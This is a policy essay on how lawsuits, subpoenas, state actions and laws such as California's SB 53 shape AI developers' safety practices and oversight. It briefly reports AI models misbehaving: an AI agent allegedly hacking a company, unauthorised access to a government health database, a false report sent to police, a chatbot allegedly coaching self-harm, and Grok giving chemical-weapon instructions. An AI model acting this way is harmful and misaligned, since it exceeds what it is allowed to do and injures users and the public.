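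After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The timing makes it plausible that Florida had some influence, but OpenAI may have decided on the pause earlier and mentioned it because it was a helpful answer to the state's lawyers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to continue the pause until independent oversight existed and to protect whistleblowers. Even if Florida did cause the pause, a state suing to protect consumers is deliberate oversight rather than a side effect of competition.

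No credible source appears to link the lawsuits to any change in how xAI tests Grok. The trial touched on xAI's safety only briefly, and courts have not forced the company to publish its testing records, so customers and officials gained little new evidence they could use to demand improvements.

### Laws and lawsuits that aim at safety

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to disclose safety information without anyone having to sue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and release a safety report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

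SB 53 covers bad practices that rivals share, which competitor suits are likely to miss. Even if every large developer gave its testers only three days, all of them would still have to publish a framework. The law's main weakness is that each developer writes its own framework. Three days of testing would break the law only if the developer had promised more, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions. The law's definition of a critical incident may also be too narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, so an agent that hacks another company might not qualify unless it deceived its developer in a dangerous way.

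Outsiders can nevertheless use the published frameworks to challenge developers. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it. Whether or not the group was right, it could make a specific accusation about a recent model from public documents, without a subpoena or years in court.

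Injury suits have preceded product changes more often than competitor suits have. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week. Like the patients who sued Merck over Vioxx, the family needs evidence about safety to prove its case. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help.

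OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. That month, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned the company of "serious concerns" about the safety of children and teenagers, according to AP News' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). Bonta, California's attorney general, then discussed the suit with Altman and said he was "encouraged" by steps the company had taken after it was filed, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In October, OpenAI signed an agreement with Bonta that commits it to continue reducing risks to teenagers.

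An official discussed the Raines' lawsuit with OpenAI's chief executive, OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks, and the official put the same subject into a binding agreement. No comparably clear evidence connects Musk's suit to a safety measure. Even the Raines' suit may not have prompted the controls, because OpenAI was also facing heavy press coverage and may have been working on them before the suit. Florida considers the controls inadequate, partly because a teenager's account need not be linked to a parent's. Moreover, an injury suit can begin only after someone has been harmed.

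More governments have followed. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. No competitor has asked a court for anything comparable.

Four nonprofits made the broadest demand on November 12, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July attack and other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police.

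The nonprofits then quote the companies' own leaders. Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The nonprofits also cite a document that Anthropic filed for its share offering in November, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This opening case uses no evidence from Musk's trial. Anthropic had already disclosed the insurance risk without a lawsuit, because securities law requires companies selling shares to tell investors about serious risks.

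Tyler Whitmer, one of the nonprofits' lawyers, had also signed the campaigners' statement calling the October 2025 terms a substantial improvement. A year later he was asking a court to halt development altogether, which suggests he did not think the attorneys general's terms were enough to control the risks.

The suit may fail before anyone examines those risks. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an advocacy group can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice, so the nonprofits can argue that they have standing. They would still have to persuade a judge to stop five of the world's largest AI developers and to decide what proof of safety would allow the developers to start again.

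## How these lawsuits can weaken oversight

A nonprofit that criticises an AI developer can end up in the developer's lawsuits without suing anyone. While OpenAI was defending itself against Musk in 2025, it sent subpoenas to groups that had campaigned against its restructuring. Some of them had also worked on SB 53, then still a bill. Discovery gives a company's rivals a way to see its records, but it also lets the company demand records from its critics.

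### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the Midas Project, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. The Midas Project had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (2025). Encode had a staff of three.

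Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine demands the company made of Encode. Five concerned links to Musk or to other named parties, such as Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and a sixth concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The other three were much broader. OpenAI wanted to know who had funded Encode, how much each donor gave and when. It also asked for everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance and possible changes to it, and for all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", according to the transcript in *OpenAI #15*, a commentary published by thezvi that is harshly critical of the company.

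The Midas Project received similar demands about its funding and OpenAI's structure. Johnston said that complying would have meant giving OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring. The group had helped produce the OpenAI Files, a report on the company's history that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff. The most worrying part for safety is that people who know about a developer's bad practices may not talk to a watchdog if the developer can demand its notes.

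The groups have described specific burdens. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He kept quiet about the details until California's governor had signed SB 53, because he did not want to distract from the bill. Legislators therefore debated an AI transparency law without knowing the full story of how one of the affected companies was treating the law's supporters.

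Kwon defended the subpoenas as a routine part of the case. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was paying for Encode's work. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only suggested changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. In a later post, which thezvi quotes, he added that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request. An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was to find out who funded the groups and whether those backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors, The Decoder reported.

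The suspicion had some basis. OpenAI told the court in August 2025 that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about joining his $97.4 billion bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent (Fortune, 2025). Musk had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so it was reasonable to ask about his current ties to the group. A group that presents itself as independent should be willing to say whether a rival developer funds it, and outsiders would benefit from knowing.

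But that would explain only some of the demands. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped with the Not For Private Gain campaign, pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. He added that three other recipients, including the Midas Project, had filed no brief in Musk's case. But they had all criticised the restructuring. Page accepted that OpenAI could ask outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment of the company, but only through narrow, well-founded requests. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

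Kwon's point about negotiation is true of lawsuits between large companies, but a group with three employees first has to find a lawyer to negotiate for it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the searches and legal fees would be expensive even for groups that fought the subpoenas, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. He compared the subpoenas to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that criticised X.

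Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team and later testified for the company at the trial, publicly criticised the subpoenas. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his whole career at risk. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but warned the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

The court seems never to have ruled on whether OpenAI's demands to the nonprofits were proper, but it did object to the wider investigation they were part of. A judge who had let OpenAI look into Musk's bid said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge then blocked further discovery about the bid and Meta's role for the time being. Encode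 sent OpenAI a written objection and says it received no reply. To overcome such an objection in federal court, a company has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. By October, Kwon was saying that discovery had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

The financial and personal burdens on these groups are the best-documented harm that any of the AI lawsuits has done to oversight. It is less certain whether the subpoenas silenced anyone. Encode continued to support SB 53, which became law, and in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. But these groups chose to speak out, and there would be no record of a former employee who decided not to call them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among several things about OpenAI's foundation that have unsettled nonprofit leaders.

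Musk's suit allowed OpenAI to subpoena its critics, which it could not have done without a pending case. Any large lawsuit would probably have given OpenAI the same power, but a suit by a rival gives the defendant an unusually good excuse to ask critics who is paying them.

### Deleted messages and avoided channels

Employees who expect a rival's lawyers to read their messages may write fewer, or use an app that deletes them. In a brief filed on February 2, 2026, in the antitrust suit over ChatGPT and the iPhone, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of deliberately using such apps. It said xAI's staff did business on Signal and XChat, which can both delete messages automatically.

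The main evidence is a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He called disappearing messages "the default way to communicate within the company." He said Musk set their conversations to disappear within a week, and that executives chose shorter periods for more sensitive subjects. He could not remember anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents for the lawsuits against OpenAI already under way.

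This witness was working for OpenAI when he made the statement, so he had an obvious interest in helping his new employer. But other courts have raised similar concerns about Musk. In 2022 a Delaware judge found that people with files relevant to Twitter's suit against Musk had likely let their Signal messages to each other delete automatically. In September 2025 the federal court hearing Musk v. OpenAI wrote that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with his text messages.

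OpenAI had asked xAI to admit or deny that its executives used such tools for matters relevant to the case. According to OpenAI, xAI first refused to answer, then denied it, saying it was not aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that nobody could be aware of messages that had disappeared. It asked the judge to order xAI to stop using the tools and to appoint a neutral expert to find out what was missing. When 9to5Mac covered the dispute that week, neither company had commented publicly and the court had not ruled. The accusation is serious and fairly specific, but it comes only from OpenAI.

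Some OpenAI employees have also worried about leaving records. The House Oversight Committee's letter to Altman quotes a report that some of them avoided a Slack channel about investing in Helion, a fusion company he had backed, because they were "worried that what they said about the transaction might wind up in court." The subject was a conflict of interest rather than a model, but these employees kept their doubts about their chief executive's proposal out of a channel where colleagues could have read them.

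Lawsuits can force people to hand over even documents that were meant to be temporary. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) reports that Sutskever had to hand over the "Brockman memo," which outsiders had known only as a "self-deleting" document. Its author may have feared a leak more than a lawsuit. Brockman's diary is an even clearer warning to executives who write down their doubts. Musk's lawyers quoted it at trial, and another judge had already ordered OpenAI to give it to the copyright plaintiffs, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported.

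Google is the best precedent because there is evidence of both why it kept fewer records and what happened as a result. In 2008, when the company faced several legal and regulatory disputes, its managers told employees to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects and made internal chats "off the record" by default, so that they disappeared after a day. Google left employees to decide which chats to save even after Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued it in 2020 over its app store. The judge, James Donato, called Google's failure to preserve the messages "deeply troubling", according to 9to5Mac. In December 2023 he told jurors they could assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic.

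Courts can punish a company for deleting messages, but only once it has a duty to preserve evidence, which begins when it expects a lawsuit. They can do even less about messages that nobody writes, because the law doesn't require employees to put their worries in an email.

If lawsuits make staff reluctant to put concerns in writing, safety reporting inside a developer could suffer. An engineer who thinks three days of testing is too short might phone a manager instead of writing a memo. The manager can forget the call or deny it. A director on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can't look it up, and the people who test the next model won't learn that someone raised the same problem before. If the engineer later goes to a regulator, there will be no memo to support the engineer's account. A written approval with a name on it would have made it easier for Murati to check whether lawyers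 had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review.

A company can also do without emails more easily than without test results. Engineers need exact records to compare models, and large developers need them for the reports that SB 53 requires. The records most at risk are probably informal ones, in which people say what they think of a schedule or a manager's decision. These often explain why a company ignored a bad result.

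There appears to be no public evidence that safety staff at any AI developer write less because of a lawsuit. The Slack channel and xAI's messages were about business, and fear of regulators or injured users could have the same effect as fear of a rival. Lawsuits could also improve record-keeping if, as Zambrano's argument implies, executives who expect to defend their decisions in court keep better records of them. The harm to safety reporting is plausible but unproven, and would be hard to prove because the evidence would be things people decided not to write.

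### Lawsuits as weapons

Musk tried to settle two days before the trial began. When Brockman turned him down, Musk replied that by the end of the week "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America", The Ringer reported. His reply is hard to read as anything but a threat to use the trial to damage them personally. It also suggests that Musk expected to gain from the testimony whether or not he won, which is the commercial gain B in the earlier formula, or at least a personal version of it.

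OpenAI had made this accusation formally a year before, in its April 2025 counterclaims. OpenAI (2025) accused Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. The counterclaims centred on Musk's offer for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI called a "sham bid". It said the price was a joke about a character in a science fiction novel and that the investors had not examined the business. One of them, Ron Baron, had committed $5 million, about a twenty-thousandth of the price. According to OpenAI, Baron suggested on television that the bid's real purpose was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at the company.

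If that is what Baron meant, Musk was looking for information about a competitor. His search could still have helped the public if he had found and published evidence of danger. But a bidder who wants business secrets has no reason to limit the search to safety information. OpenAI also says its board had to pay for legal and financial advice on an offer it believed was fake.

OpenAI's filing was partly an attack on a rival's safety record. It cited a study that gave xAI zero out of five for risk management, and a news report that Grok had provided detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. Both facts are relevant to safety and might have been new to some readers of the filing. But the press had already published them, so OpenAI did not use discovery to find them, and it did not confirm them.

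OpenAI listed Musk's call for a "moratorium" on advanced AI as part of his alleged harassment, saying he wanted to slow OpenAI down while he built a competitor. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause and incorporated xAI, so his motives deserve suspicion. But thousands of people with no AI company also signed the letter, including Stuart Russell, who later testified as Musk's expert. When a company describes a safety argument as a competitor's tactic, it becomes easier to dismiss everyone else who makes the argument. We can only guess how much this has happened.

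Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim*, 2025). California law broadly protects people from being sued over what they say in litigation, but she found that Musk's publicity for the bid was too far removed from it to qualify (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). She did not decide that the bid was fake or that calling for a pause was unlawful. The status of the counterclaims since the May 2026 verdict on Musk's own claims is unclear.

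OpenAI also took the dispute to public officials. On April 6, 2026, three weeks before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk. According to Bloomberg Law, he wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried to "wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain". Those two officials also supervise OpenAI's safety commitments. Investigating such a request would leave their staff less time for that work, and they have to read even the requests they refuse. Neither appears to have announced an investigation.

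Musk's companies have also used discovery aggressively. In the antitrust suit, xAI asked for OpenAI's source code, Jan Leike's files, and documents from a Korean messaging company, and got none of them. On its public page about the feud with Musk, OpenAI cites the attempt to get the code as proof that he wanted to "weaponize the legal system". An equally good explanation is that xAI's lawyers asked for as much as they could and expected the judge to cut it down, which is how Kwon defended OpenAI's subpoenas.

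In July 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers struck out some of OpenAI's defences as "irrelevant, redundant or immaterial" and wrote that Musk and OpenAI "have repeatedly over-litigated this case", according to MLex's *OpenAI defenses in Musk lawsuit over nonprofit status narrowed by US judge* (2025). The tactics are well documented, but their effect on safety is unclear. Nobody has shown that either company took people or money away from safety work to pay for the litigation, which both could afford.

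### When a lawsuit counts as a sham

US law usually protects a company that sues a competitor, even if the company hopes the suit will harm the competitor. This protection, called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, comes from the constitutional right to petition the government, including the courts. It doesn't cover sham lawsuits, so a company that uses one to suppress competition can be liable under antitrust law.

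The Supreme Court set the modern test in Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures (1993). A resort hotel rented films on videodisc to its guests, and several film studios sued it for copyright infringement. The hotel argued that the suit was a sham. The studios lost their copyright claim, but the Court held that their suit was still protected because they had good reason to think they might win.

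Under this test, a judge first asks whether the suit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically have expected to succeed. The judge considers motive only if the suit was baseless, and then asks whether the plaintiff wanted to hurt its competitor through the cost and delay of the litigation itself instead of through a judgment. A defendant that proves both still has to prove the rest of an antitrust case, including harm to competition.

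In the earlier formula's terms, the judge looks at p, the chance of winning, before B, the gain from suing whatever the result. A company with a weak but respectable claim is therefore safe even if B is its only real reason for suing. Critics worry most about cases like this. Musk's motives may have been as bad as OpenAI says, but Gonzalez Rogers thought his main claims strong enough for a jury, so it would be very difficult to call them baseless, even though the jurors rejected them in two hours.

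xAI's trade secret suit looks weaker, since Judge Lin dismissed it twice. Even so, a complaint can lack an essential fact without being hopeless, and xAI had evidence that an engineer took its files. It failed to connect OpenAI to the theft.

The Ninth Circuit uses a somewhat easier test when a company files a series of suits. It asks whether the company filed them to harass, without regard to their merits. In USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council (1994), the court found no sham because 15 of the 29 suits and other proceedings had succeeded. OpenAI lists several defeats for Musk, including the jury verdict, the trade secret case and a complaint that Brazil's competition regulator rejected. But the antitrust suit survived a motion to dismiss and is due for trial, which makes the series harder to describe as baseless.

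A looser sham exception would catch more abuse but also deter useful plaintiffs. McNeil-PPC sued over Listerine to protect its floss sales, and it would have been absurd to punish it for that. Judges' control over discovery is a better tool, because they can refuse an excessive demand without first deciding why a company made it. In federal court, they can also make a company's lawyers pay when a subpoena puts an undue burden on someone outside the case. That would have helped the Midas Project more than the sham exception.

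### Agreements to slow down

AI developers might also cooperate less on safety if they fear lawsuits from one another. The case people cite for this is an antitrust suit filed against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in San Francisco's federal court district on September 18, 2026. The plaintiffs, however, are four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini rather than competitors, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

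The suit stems from a September 12 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal deal between rivals to make progress slower than it would be under competition, and that customers would get less for their money. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that AI could "kill us all" if companies controlled its safety through "private self-serving agreements".

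The companies had not commented by the next day, and it is unclear how far the case has progressed since. One serious difficulty for the subscribers is that antitrust law forbids agreements, and four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed to do anything. A company that slows down on its own also faces much less legal risk than one that coordinates with its rivals. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI told Florida's lawyers that it had paused training its most capable models, so the suit evidently did not deter it from doing so.

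If there was an agreement, though, good intentions might not make it legal. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agreed to delay their models would be making a similar argument. A shared testing standard would be easier to defend, because courts usually treat such standards more leniently than limits on output.

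Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before it began. Amodei's caution shows that antitrust law was affecting developers' plans for cooperation before anyone had sued over it.

Suits between developers could add to this reluctance. OpenAI's lawyers might well forbid its safety researchers to describe a worrying test result to someone at xAI, because xAI is suing OpenAI. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not suing each other, published the results of safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI and xAI do not appear to have done anything similar, but xAI was publishing little about safety anyway, so the lawsuits may have played no part.

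There is also evidence against the theory. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal on the same day, less than four months after their trial and while Musk's companies were still suing OpenAI over the iPhone. A public statement requires very little of them, and working together on a model's security would be a much better test. Still, one of the most bitter feuds in the industry did not stop them from publicly agreeing that the industry should slow down.

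Developers could therefore plausibly stop cooperating, though the subscribers' suit shows only a threat to that cooperation. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the subscribers can request the developers' private messages about how fast to build AI and what the developers fear. Those messages would be central to the claim, because the companies would have to explain why they wanted to slow down. The subscribers might then obtain more evidence about safety than any competitor has, but this could also give the developers a strong reason not to hold such discussions again.
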